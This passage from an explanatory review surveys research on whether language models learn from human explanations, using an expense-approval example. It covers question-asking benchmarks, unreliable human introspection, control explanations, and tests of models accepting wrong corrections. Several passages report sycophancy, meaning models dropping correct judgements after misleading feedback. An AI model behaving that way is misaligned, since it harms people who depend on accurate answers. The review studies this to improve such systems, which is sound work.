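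*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same method to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. After training on mathematics, it nearly matched the bigger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard set of mathematics problems with feedback. The same training raised its average score on abstract puzzles, programming and linguistic puzzles, again with a teacher's feedback, from 31.9 to 38.9, while training on single answers made no difference. Automatic checks of the untrained models' dialogues flagged the teacher for giving away the answer in only about 0.3% of cases.

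They also tested the model on ten tasks without a teacher, including mazes and word games. The average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7, although scores fell on two tasks, including code editing. On the task most relevant to learning from people, finding out a user's preferences, the score rose from 29.3 to 32.5. That is a modest gain, but the model had trained only on mathematics.

In a dialogue that Klissarov and colleagues reproduce, the untrained model received precise corrections and repeated the same wrong answer each time. The trained model changed its approach after each hint and eventually solved the problem. Training of this kind could therefore help models use the replies they get, as well as ask better questions.

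Training a model with the expense expert would be harder than training it with these simulated teachers. A program can check a mathematical answer, but only the expert or someone like her can say whether the company should have paid. The simulated teacher's hints also came from a model that had the right answer, so the student nearly always benefited from accepting them. A model trained this way might accept a person's mistaken reply just as readily. Klissarov and colleagues raise a related concern, that the training could encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with people or please them rather than be accurate.

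The reward also covers only the current problem. For the Sunday dinner, "Should the company pay?" would earn the full reward, even though the reply would be only a label. To train a model to ask for reusable reasons, developers could delay the reward until the model had used the reply on several related claims, including ones that look similar but have the opposite answer. Each training dialogue would then need a set of claims that somebody had already checked. Klissarov and colleagues say that turning what a model learns in conversation into lasting knowledge is an unsolved problem.

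### Picking out the missing fact

A dialogue can succeed for many reasons, so its result is a rough measure of how well a model chooses questions. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests that choice separately by giving models problems that each lack one necessary fact and having them pick the right question from a list. A question is right if its answer isn't given in the problem or deducible from it, and would be enough to solve the problem. For example, suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many are left. The right question is how many she had at the start. Asking how many she ate is useless because that number is already given.

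The best models chose the right question in more than 90% of school mathematics problems, but none reached 50% on logic puzzles or on planning how to stack blocks. These problems were longer, with about 40 possible questions on average, but they were unambiguous. A mechanical search, working back ten steps from the goal, found the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems. The difficulty of solving the problems does not fully explain the models' low scores. When Li, Kim and Wang counted only problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, the scores on logic puzzles hardly changed, and the best planning score rose only to 54%.

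The tests ran from June 2024 to March 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, which have improved greatly on HiL-Bench's tests of how well they ask questions. The separation between skill at solving problems and skill at asking questions is more likely to last, because training on complete problems gives a model no practice in noticing what is missing.

QuestBench also doesn't test whether a model can find a gap in the rules themselves, which matters for learning from explanations. Its problems state all the rules and omit one fact. For the Sunday dinner, the equivalent question is "Who chose the date?", which the employee could answer. But the expense model is missing part of the rule, so it needs to ask "Does it matter who chose the date?" Only the expert can answer that, and the model can't pick the question from a list because it has to think of the possibility first.

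## Whether people can say why they judge as they do

Suppose the model does ask the finance expert whether it matters who chose the date. She says that it does, because the employee could not have avoided the expense. She may be remembering her reason for approving the Sunday dinner, or she may be working out a sensible reason now. The model can't tell which, and quite possibly she can't either.

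### Causes that people miss

Psychologists test reports like hers by changing something that influences people's behaviour and then asking them why they acted as they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several such experiments. In one, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that position could have mattered when the interviewer asked.

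In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered simple questions. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for instance, was meant to make them think of Tide when they had to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

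Some of those reasons may have been true. About half of the students who gave an intended answer would probably have given it anyway, and a mother's choice of detergent is a reasonable explanation for such an answer. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that the factor they controlled may have been only one of several causes, so people could have been right that something else mattered more.

People who reversed cause and effect are harder to defend. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these traits had made them dislike him. But the traits were essentially the same in both versions, so the students' dislike must have affected how they saw the traits. An expert who wants to approve a large client's dinner might likewise be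 too easily convinced that the client fixed the date, and then sincerely give that as her reason.

A further experiment suggests where such explanations come from. Students read part of a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some of them, the researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the story, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the story more moving. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect, so the readers' explanation probably came from shared beliefs about what moves people and not from memory. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people pick a plausible cause, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible and easy to notice.

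On that view, the expert would mention the client's choice of date if it had influenced her, but she might also mention it if the client's size had influenced her instead. Her colleagues could have guessed the same reason without seeing her decide.

The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics objected that they had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The stockings also gave people no good reason to prefer any pair, whereas an expert who works through a written policy line by line can probably say which line settled the claim.

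The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, but may reconstruct or interpret their thinking if asked "why?" later. This conflicts less with Nisbett and Wilson's experiments than it may seem, because they asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event. They acknowledge that they did not try interrupting people mid-judgement or coaching them to observe their own thinking.

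The finance expert could therefore think aloud while she reads a claim, instead of explaining her decision afterwards. If she says "Sunday, but here's the client's email" before she decides, that at least shows she noticed the email in time for it to affect her decision. Thinking aloud would still miss influences she didn't notice, such as a familiar company name making the claim look more trustworthy. It also produces fragments, which someone would have to turn into a rule.

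### Explaining a choice one did not make

Group experiments like the one with the stockings usually can't show which individuals were wrong about their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, participants also had to explain their choice with the photograph in front of them. For three of these six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

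Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time. The total was at most 26% even when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Longer viewing helped a little, but even people with unlimited time and very different faces to compare noticed no more than 27% of the switches at the time.

Some people then praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others also missed the switch but described the face they had really chosen, saying they liked her smile when the woman they were now shown looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch scored all of them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations given after a switch and the rest. A system would therefore not have gained by trusting detailed, confident explanations more.

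Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, in which invented reasons are the norm and truthful ones are what needs proof. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people who received the right photograph may have been remembering real reasons, even though those reasons sounded just like the invented ones. Shyness probably doesn't explain why people said nothing about the switches, as Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled it out. The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas after people had chosen their favourite, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

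Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that guided interviews made people notice the switch more often. This suggests that people can recall more about how they made a judgement than they report when simply asked "why?", but guided interviews take much longer than the minute or two an expert might spend on a query.

If a system wrongly recorded that a finance expert had refused a claim and asked her why, she might well give a reason. She may remember her decisions better than people remember choosing between two faces, a choice that matters little to them. The result is also a reason to be cautious about people's approval of summaries that a model writes for them, such as the values cards that GPT-4 drafted for the moral graph, because people who will defend a photograph they rejected may also approve a value they don't hold.

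### Why some judgements are hard to explain

Even someone who remembered a judgement perfectly would have to decide what counts as explaining it. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) divides the explanations that people write for language systems into three kinds. In the expense case, they might look like this.

| Kind of explanation | The expert's reply about the Sunday dinner | What the model still has to work out |
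|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "See the client's email." | Why the email matters |
| Mechanism | "The client chose the date, so he couldn't avoid the cost." | What else counts as unavoidable |
| Procedure | "If a client's written invitation names a weekend date, pay." | What to do if the client telephoned |

The kind of reason people give depends on the question. Asking why a case has its label is too open-ended, so researchers ask something narrower, and small differences in wording may change the answers. For film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important phrases that would tell someone to see the film, while another team asked for all words that reflected the reviewer's opinion. For some labels, people have nothing to point to. A comment is harmless because it contains no personal attack, and an expert may have no reason for approving an ordinary train ticket except that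 nothing is wrong with it.

People can also judge a case without being able to explain it. In an example Tan borrows, most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. In other tasks, such as predicting which messages will become popular, people can't reliably give the right answer but will still offer an explanation if asked. Even when they understand a case fully, they leave out steps that seem obvious to them. For example, one explanation in the e-SNLI collection, meant to show why men at a gay pride festival are attending a festival, reads only "The men are attending the festival."

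Tan argues that incomplete explanations can still be very useful if researchers know what people tend to leave out. This conclusion comes from a review of earlier work, and the review doesn't measure how much a model loses when a step is missing. The expense model can work out that Sunday is part of the weekend, so the expert can safely leave that out. But if the expert omits that alcohol is never covered, the model can't supply the rule.

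### Inferring what experts leave out

Experts may leave things out because they can't put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this problem of tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". Nisbett and Wilson's title describes almost the reverse problem, that people tell more than they know. One possible remedy is to work from what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

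Cho and colleagues used a collection of real conversations between tutors and young schoolchildren, each ending with a mistake by the pupil. Each mistake was paired with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Wang and colleagues, who built the collection, had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues compared this framework with guidance that GPT-4o wrote after reading 320 of the conversations. They also had GPT-4o write one version of the guidance without seeing any conversations, and another, based on the conversations, with exactly three steps.

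In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each read one set of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. Cho and colleagues compared how the novices' replies and the experts' replies to the same mistakes scored for usefulness and caring.

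| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies, compared with no guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| The experts' framework | +0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | +0.432 | 0.482 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in three steps | +0.623 | 0.463 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in any form | +0.716 | −0.088 |

The guidance from the last row beat the experts' framework by 0.246 points in the first study and narrowed the novices' gap by a further 0.517 in the second. The novices were then estimated to be slightly ahead of the experts, but given the wide margin of error, they could still have been well behind. What the experts had put into words made GPT-4o's replies clearly better than no guidance did, but it was no better than what GPT-4o could write about tutoring without seeing any expert replies.

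The difference was clearest in how caring the replies were. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. The guidance from conversations has the tutor begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. In the experts' framework, encouragement is one of about ten possible strategies, so a novice could easily miss it. Around 60% of replies from novices who had read the guidance from conversations opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

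Experienced tutors can probably say "praise the effort first". They may have thought it too obvious to mention, or it may have become less prominent when the interviewers turned their interviews into a framework. In that case, the result reflects how the interviewers organised the answers as much as it reflects knowledge that nobody can express. Forcing GPT-4o's own guidance into three steps also made its replies slightly worse, which supports this reading.

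By subtraction, the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies with no guidance. Either the experts were hardly better than an unguided model, or the scoring missed much of what makes them good. Cho and colleagues checked the scores against eight people with tutoring experience, who ranked replies much as GPT-4o did overall (a correlation of 0.71) but agreed with it less about usefulness (0.54). Results were similar when Grok 4 Fast, a different company's model, did the scoring. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

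General advice from two college websites on how to correct students did about as well overall as the guidance from conversations. The guidance from conversations led to more useful replies, while the general advice led to replies that were at least as caring. This suggests that experts' replies contain something specific about teaching mathematics, but that general tutoring advice can also supply the caring tone that gave GPT-4o's guidance its advantage over the experts' framework. The results held when newer Claude models did all the work, but reversed with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, and the experts' framework did better.

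These results don't show that GPT-4o explained the experts better than they explained themselves, despite the paper's title, because guidance can improve replies without describing what an expert was thinking. Still, the results support having the expense model draft a policy from past decisions for the expert to check, since the draft could include things she would leave out if she wrote it herself.

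### Reasons written to fit a label

Past expense decisions usually come without any explanation or conversation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to infer people's reasoning from their ratings alone. The rated items included short stories, student essays, translations and chatbot replies. They had a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, rate each item 16 times. They kept the first piece of reasoning that led to the same rating the person had given.

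They then trained a small model on the reasoning, and its average agreement with human ratings rose from 0.197 to 0.281, on a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. Training on the ratings alone left agreement at 0.191, but that model also couldn't reason before answering. They used the reasoning again to rewrite the instructions for raters. For example, they added details about fragmented or disconnected elements to the vague description "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". With the new instructions, the average agreement of four large models with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361. However, the trained model's agreement fell from 0.275 to 0.048 on how engaging a story is, perhaps the most personal of the judgements.

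Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the inferred reasoning resembled the raters' own. Matching the rating is weak evidence that it did, because a model guessing at random on a five-point scale would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time. If the only options were "pay" and "refuse", it would almost always match at least once.

This matters most when the real reason is a bad one. If the expert approved a dinner because the client was large, a reasoning model that looked only at that claim would probably find a respectable argument for approving it. Like the students who had not read about the messy crib, it would be guessing at causes from general beliefs about what is plausible. Reading many of her decisions together is safer, because a preference for large clients would show up as a pattern. If that pattern doesn't match the reason she gives, the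 difference is worth asking her about.

### Steering the person who answers

So far, the person has explained her judgement without help from the model. If the model also shows her its own answer and reasons, they may change what she says.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested this with a simple classifier that learned to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The 36 participants answered questions about the cases where its predictions were least certain. A third saw only the details of the person in each case, a third also saw the classifier's prediction, and a third saw the details, the prediction and a bar chart of the features behind it.

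Showing the chart with the prediction, instead of the prediction alone, helped participants who had done well in a practice round label more accurately. It made those who had done badly less accurate and more likely to agree with the classifier when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues found no significant harm to the classifier that learned from these labels, but with 12 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

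The chart also had benefits. Participants who saw it appropriately trusted the classifier less when it was early in its training and more once it had improved. Their comments were also more varied. People without the chart wrote mostly about the person's job, while those who saw it objected to how the classifier used particular features, for example that it put too much weight on being married.

However, almost all of these comments were about features already on the chart, and only one participant suggested adding a missing one. This is worrying for the expense model, whose problem with the Sunday dinner was that it had never considered the employee's choice. If it showed the expert a list with "weekend", "client present" and "amount", she might adjust the list without noticing that the employee's choice was missing.

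Ghai and colleagues' results also show a problem with asking people about the cases a model is uncertain about. Among participants who saw no prediction, accuracy fell from 66.7% with an early version of the classifier to 54.2% with a later one, because the cases the later version was still uncertain about were hard for people as well. An expense expert is in a stronger position because she knows the policy and partly decides what it is, but her answers will still be least reliable on the claims a good model sends her.

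Written arguments can shift people's judgements even on matters of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible 200 answers to everyday questions were. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the expected answer was the bedroom. Each answer came with an argument by GPT-4o for it, against it, or both. They compared the average ratings with those that other people gave without seeing any argument.

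| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

The two figures in each cell are the changes for two separate sets of questions. Arguments against correct answers had by far the largest effect, but even arguments in favour of correct answers lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious, so an argument that an answer is plausible makes them wonder whether it is only plausible. Correct answers still lost about 0.7 points when people saw arguments on both sides. The ratings with and without arguments came from different people, so the study can't show how many individuals changed their minds, and some of the change in ratings may come from differences between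 the groups.

An argument for refusing the dinner in an expense query could therefore push the expert towards the wrong label, and an argument for paying might make her doubt the right one. The obvious precaution is to get her decision and her reason before showing her the model's reasoning to correct. This order matters even more for reasons than for labels, because she may adopt the model's suggestion that weekend meals are a matter of budget and repeat it as her own. The model would then store its own guess as an expert's explanation.

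### When an inaccurate report is still a good rule

If the client's size did sway the expert, her remark about choice is a false report of her decision. It may still be a good rule for the company, because it applies equally to large and small clients and she could defend it to an auditor. It might even become her real reason in later decisions, for example if she rereads it after a week, agrees that the company should decide this way, and approves a small client's Sunday lunch because of it.

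However, people readily agree with reasons they never had, so an expert's endorsement means more if she has seen what the rule would change. The model could look for past decisions that conflict with her stated reason, such as a claim for a small client's Sunday lunch that she refused in March, and show her the claim without arguing for either result. She might decide that the refusal was a mistake, which would put the rule above her earlier judgement. She might point out that the client had also offered a weekday, which would make the refusal consistent with the rule. If she stands by the refusal but can't say how the two cases differ, the model should not treat her reason as settled, however confidently she gave it.

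## Whether a model uses the content of an explanation it is given

Suppose a model has the expert's remark about choice in its input and correctly approves a claim for a Saturday hotel. The meaning of the remark may have made no difference. The solved dinner claim beside it already shows that the company sometimes pays for weekend expenses, and any sentence that sounds like a reason for paying might have led the model to the same answer. To test this, researchers replace the remark with text that lacks its meaning but resembles it in other respects.

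### Control explanations

Such a replacement is a *control explanation*. The table shows three for the Sunday dinner, each as long as the real explanation.

| Text after the dinner claim | What it has in common with the real explanation |
|---|---|
| "The client chose the date so he couldn't avoid the cost." | (the real explanation) |
| "avoid the chose cost he date so the client couldn't the" | The same words |
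| "The restaurant is near the station and it opens at six." | A true statement about the same claim |
| "The train was the cheapest way to reach the client's office." | A real reason for paying, but for another claim |

If the model handles new claims equally well with the scrambled version, words such as "client" and "date" were enough to help it. If it does equally well with the sentence about the restaurant, the extra text helped for some reason unrelated to the policy. The sentence about the train is the strictest control because it also fits the label. If the model does as well with that sentence as with the real explanation, it may have learned that the company tends to pay without learning when it pays.

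The model also has to do better with the real explanation than with no explanation. If it does worse with a control than with the real explanation, the control's irrelevant text may have lowered its performance, and the real explanation might not have helped.

Many reported gains come from weaker comparisons. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), language models' average score for predicting disease rose from 0.563 to 0.648 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) after they saw worked examples with written reasoning. One model also mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, up from 13%. But the baseline prompts had no examples, so the labels in the examples could account for much of the improvement.

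In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) added explanations to examples from 40 difficult tasks and compared them with three controls: scrambled explanations, true statements that explained nothing, and explanations of other examples. The real explanations helped more than the controls, which suggests that their meaning mattered. However, only large models benefited, and *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) describes the improvement as marginal even for a model with 280 billion weights.

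### Gains that came from something else

The position of the explanations in a prompt's examples affects what an experiment can show. If each explanation comes before the answer, the model will also write an explanation before answering the new case, and writing it may help. If each explanation comes after the answer, the model answers first, so any gain must come from having the examples' explanations in its input. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two stronger of its four models.

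| Model and task | No explanations | Explanation after the answer | Explanation before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, linking two facts | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| InstructGPT, questions with misleading paragraphs | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002, linking two facts | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| text-davinci-002, questions with misleading paragraphs | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
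| text-davinci-002, e-SNLI | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

text-davinci-002 improved on all three tasks when the explanation came before the answer, but only on the invented puzzles that require linking two facts when it came after. The gains on the other two tasks therefore probably came from writing out its reasoning. Some of the differences are uncertain. The 75.6% on e-SNLI, for instance, varied by several points with the choice of examples. The two weaker models, OPT and the original GPT-3, often did worse with explanations than without. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of delaying the answer by having models write a similar amount of neutral filler, instead of reasoning, before they answer.

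Zhou and colleagues' system shows that a classifier can benefit from explanations even when many of them are illogical. For each e-SNLI case, GPT-3 wrote one explanation for every possible label, and a much smaller classifier read them and chose a label. The classifier got 84.3% right, compared with 78.6% for the best method without explanations. But only 45% of GPT-3's explanations for the correct label logically supported it.

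Zhou and colleagues then replaced nouns and verbs in the explanations with random ones, turning "The man is smiling, not frowning" into "The sailor is creating, not working". The classifier changed its answer in only 4.5% of cases, and never on a second dataset built from sentence templates. The replacements had left in place phrases that go with particular labels, such as "not know", which usually appears in explanations of why one sentence neither follows from another nor contradicts it. Similarly, if the finance expert always wrote "had no choice" when she approved a claim, a classifier could learn to approve any claim whose explanation contained that phrase.

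The result is only limited evidence against explanations in general, because GPT-3 wrote the explanations the classifier read, and the classifier had learned to cope with bad ones. Zhou and colleagues also combined this classifier with one that never saw explanations, which may have kept some answers from changing. Still, the experiment shows that hiding the label from a model is not enough to make it rely on the explanation. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) uses prompts that present people's explanations as comments without their labels, but the wording of a comment can still reveal the label.

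A model's score can improve just because its answers are formatted differently. On a set of school mathematics problems, common grading software took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it marked some correct replies wrong. Worked examples raised scores by showing models the expected format. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) corrected the grading and found that recent models usually did at least as well without examples.

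### What newer models do with explanations

Cheng and colleagues also damaged the worked solutions in their prompts by shuffling all the words, or by replacing half or all of them with "XXX". The accuracy of Qwen2.5 models changed little in most settings, even though the undamaged solutions included some by stronger models. Older models such as Llama 2 7B did benefit from worked examples. The newer models had probably already learned the methods in training, which would make the examples redundant.

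An explanation can also be redundant because the rest of the prompt implies it. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) showed models a wrong solution and a right one, with or without an explanation of the mistake. On competition mathematics, Llama 3 70B solved 48.1% of new problems with the explanations, 48.4% without them, and 43.9% when it saw only right solutions. Across seven models and several tasks, leaving out the explanation worked slightly better on average. The models could apparently find the mistake by comparing the two solutions.

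Worked examples can make reasoning models less accurate. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five small reasoning models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. One example reduced accuracy on a hard mathematics competition by roughly 6–16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. The models used the content of the examples, but badly. In one case, the example problem did not allow people to sit in adjacent seats. The new problem allowed two people to sit together but not three in a row, and the model applied the stricter rule from the example.

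Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting the work into three steps. The model first notes how the two problems differ, then writes down which techniques carry over, and finally solves the new problem without seeing the old solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on the competition this way, up from 34% when it answered directly. The method also did better than other ways of using extra computation. In the expense system, the model could work out how the hotel differs from the dinner before applying the reason, so that it doesn't just copy "pay".

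Mathematics is a poor guide to workplace rules, though, because a model can often solve the problem without help. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) included judgements about everyday situations, sarcasm and whether one sentence follows from another. Four non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, received six solved examples without explanations, with explanations, or with explanations swapped between examples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns give the change in percentage points.

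| Task | No explanations | People's explanations | GPT-4o-mini's explanations | Swapping people's | Swapping GPT-4o-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.9 | +0.2 | −12.4 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 72.6 | 70.1 | −10.6 | −16.2 |
| Sarcasm | 58.7 | not tested | 80.1 | not tested | −3.3 |
| True/false logic | 67.1 | not tested | 90.0 | not tested | −18.1 |

People's explanations did not help on average. On everyday questions, swapping explanations between examples made no difference, so the models seem to have gained nothing from having each explanation matched to its example. On e-SNLI, swapping them lowered scores by more than 10 points, even though the correctly matched ones had added almost nothing. The models were clearly sensitive to the text, but that doesn't mean they learned from it.

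Most of the large gain on sarcasm probably didn't come from the explanations' content, since swapping explanations between examples lowered the score by only about 3 points. The models also reached 75.2% on that task when prompted to reason step by step without examples. On true/false logic, the match between explanation and example mattered much more. These comparisons are approximate because Dhaini and colleagues measured the effect of swapping on a different selection of examples.

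Another weakness of random swapping is that the new explanation may argue for a different label. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this. Its models saw four people's labels and explanations for a pair of sentences, then estimated how 100 people had divided between the three possible labels for that pair. With this help, the average gap between GPT-4o's estimate and the actual division fell from 0.289 to 0.223 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3's estimates became clearly worse when the explanations were replaced with irrelevant ones that supported the same labels. Of the experiments here, this one gives the best evidence that a language model uses what an explanation says and not just which label it supports. It doesn't test transfer, because the explanations were about the same case the model had to judge.

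None of these newer experiments tests a strong reasoning model on a local rule that it can't already know or work out from the examples, which is where a person's explanation should be most useful. Hase and Bansal's invented counting task came close, but their model was from 2019. Such a test could use the two Saturday hotels from the expense system. Given the real explanation, the model should pay for the hotel before the client's site visit and refuse the other. If it gets the sentence about the train instead, it should have no good basis for treating them differently.

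### Learning the suggested reason when a shortcut exists

The two hotels are easy to confuse because several rules fit the dinner. Training data often fits several rules too, and an explanation could help by showing which one to learn. Tao and Shokri (2025) tested this in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, using small image classifiers and highlights as explanations. In one dataset of simple drawings, foxes have triangular heads, cats have round heads, and both have rectangular bodies. The highlight marks a corner of the triangle or part of the circle.

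Training alternates between two steps. First, the classifier learns from the label and the whole picture. Then the procedure blanks out everything outside the highlighted area and adjusts one layer of the network so that its features for the whole picture become more like those for the highlighted area. This pushes the classifier to base its decision on the head.

To check what the classifiers had learned, Tao and Shokri removed the bodies from the test drawings, leaving only triangles and circles. After training on 50 drawings, classifiers that had learned from highlights got 77.2% right, compared with 58.7% for those that had learned from labels alone. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 91.6% and 84.6%. Highlights also made training more consistent. Different classifiers trained on the same 50 drawings agreed 92.7% of the time with highlights but only 56.0% without them, which is little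 better than chance for two categories.

Tao and Shokri then added a shortcut to the training pictures. Every fox picture had a small square in the top left corner and every cat picture had one in the top right, so a classifier could get every label right without using the animal's appearance. The test pictures had no squares. Classifiers trained with highlights were the most accurate on these pictures for every dataset and training size, including photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in the size of their beaks.

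By contrast, when two comparisons always agreed in Hase and Bansal's training data, their model did not learn to rely on the one that the explanation supported. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is that Tao and Shokri's training pushes the classifier towards the highlighted features, while a model can ignore an explanation in its input. The way training uses a highlight does matter, because an earlier method that penalises classifiers for relying on parts of the picture outside the highlight rarely beat labels alone in Tao and Shokri's tests.

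Tao and Shokri concede that their method can't make a classifier use only the right reason. It also gave no advantage on the triangles and circles when 90% of 1,000 training drawings came from one category.

### Mistaken explanations

A learner that adopts people's reasons will also adopt some of their mistakes. It could avoid this by ignoring explanations. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), for example, found that training on human reasoning worked just as well after a quarter of it was made wrong. Such robustness would not help the finance expert, because her correct reasons wouldn't affect the model either.

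Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, measured how models respond to human mistakes in content moderation. Each model first judged whether a post was hateful. It then received a human annotator's incorrect label, with or without a misleading reason, and judged the post again. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements on one of their two datasets.

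| Model | First judgement | After a wrong label | After a wrong label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9 | 80.5 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8 | 64.7 | 60.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6 | 41.8 | 49.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3 | 74.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 52.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 | 24.2 | 6.1 |

GPT-5.1 changed about 4% of its correct judgements after a wrong label and about 15% after a wrong label with a reason. Three of the four large declines in the last column belong to small models, so larger models may do better. But Claude 4.5 did badly even though its first judgements were the most accurate. It was the only model that resisted better when the annotator gave a reason, perhaps because it could find fault with the reason. Several of these models already have successors, which may behave differently.

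The effect of wrong reasons could also depend on whether a post was hateful. On the other dataset, they made Gemma4-E4B reverse 77% of its correct judgements of harmless posts but only 2% of its correct judgements of hateful ones. Llama 3.1 8B reversed more than 90% of both. A single average would hide that Gemma4-E4B's mistakes were almost all harmless posts judged hateful.

Lu and colleagues also gave two of the models correct feedback, so we can compare how often a model accepts good and bad corrections. The figures below are calculated from Gemma4-E4B's accuracy on the first dataset.

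| Feedback that contradicts the model | Right corrections accepted | Wrong corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 23% | 5% |
| Label and reason | 75% | 40% |

Gemma4-E4B changed its answer much more often when corrections came with reasons, but it was less discriminating. It was more than four times as likely to accept a right correction as a wrong one when given labels alone, but less than twice as likely when given reasons too. Adding reasons would still improve its overall accuracy if more than about 40% of the corrections were right, which a competent expert should easily manage. The wrong reasons in the study were deliberately misleading, so an expert's honest mistakes might be less persuasive.

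This calculation counts only the case under discussion, but if the expense system stores a mistaken reason, later claims would also be affected. The rates may also differ for expenses, because judgements of hatefulness are partly subjective, while an expense expert usually knows more than the model.

Asking a model to reconsider only partly reverses the effect of misleading feedback. Lu and colleagues tried this after the most damaging kind of feedback, which combined a misleading reason with a changed rule for what counts as hateful. An instruction to set the annotator's opinion aside raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22% to 44%, still far below its original 76%, and raised Gemma4-E4B's by only about 2 points. Neither of the two models given a neutral request to reconsider returned to its original judgements.

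The expense system would be safer if it recorded the model's decision and reasoning before the model read the expert's reply. If the reply reverses the decision, comparing the new reason with past decisions can catch a mistake and show whether the expert stands by what she wrote. For example, an old refusal of a client dinner above the spending limit would show that "pay for any meal with a client" is too broad.

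## Keeping explanations in a memory and finding them again

A system can compare a new reason with past decisions only if it has kept both. An explanation memory can store them even when the company can't change the model's weights, but the system has to find the right entry whenever a new claim arrives.

### Two early memories

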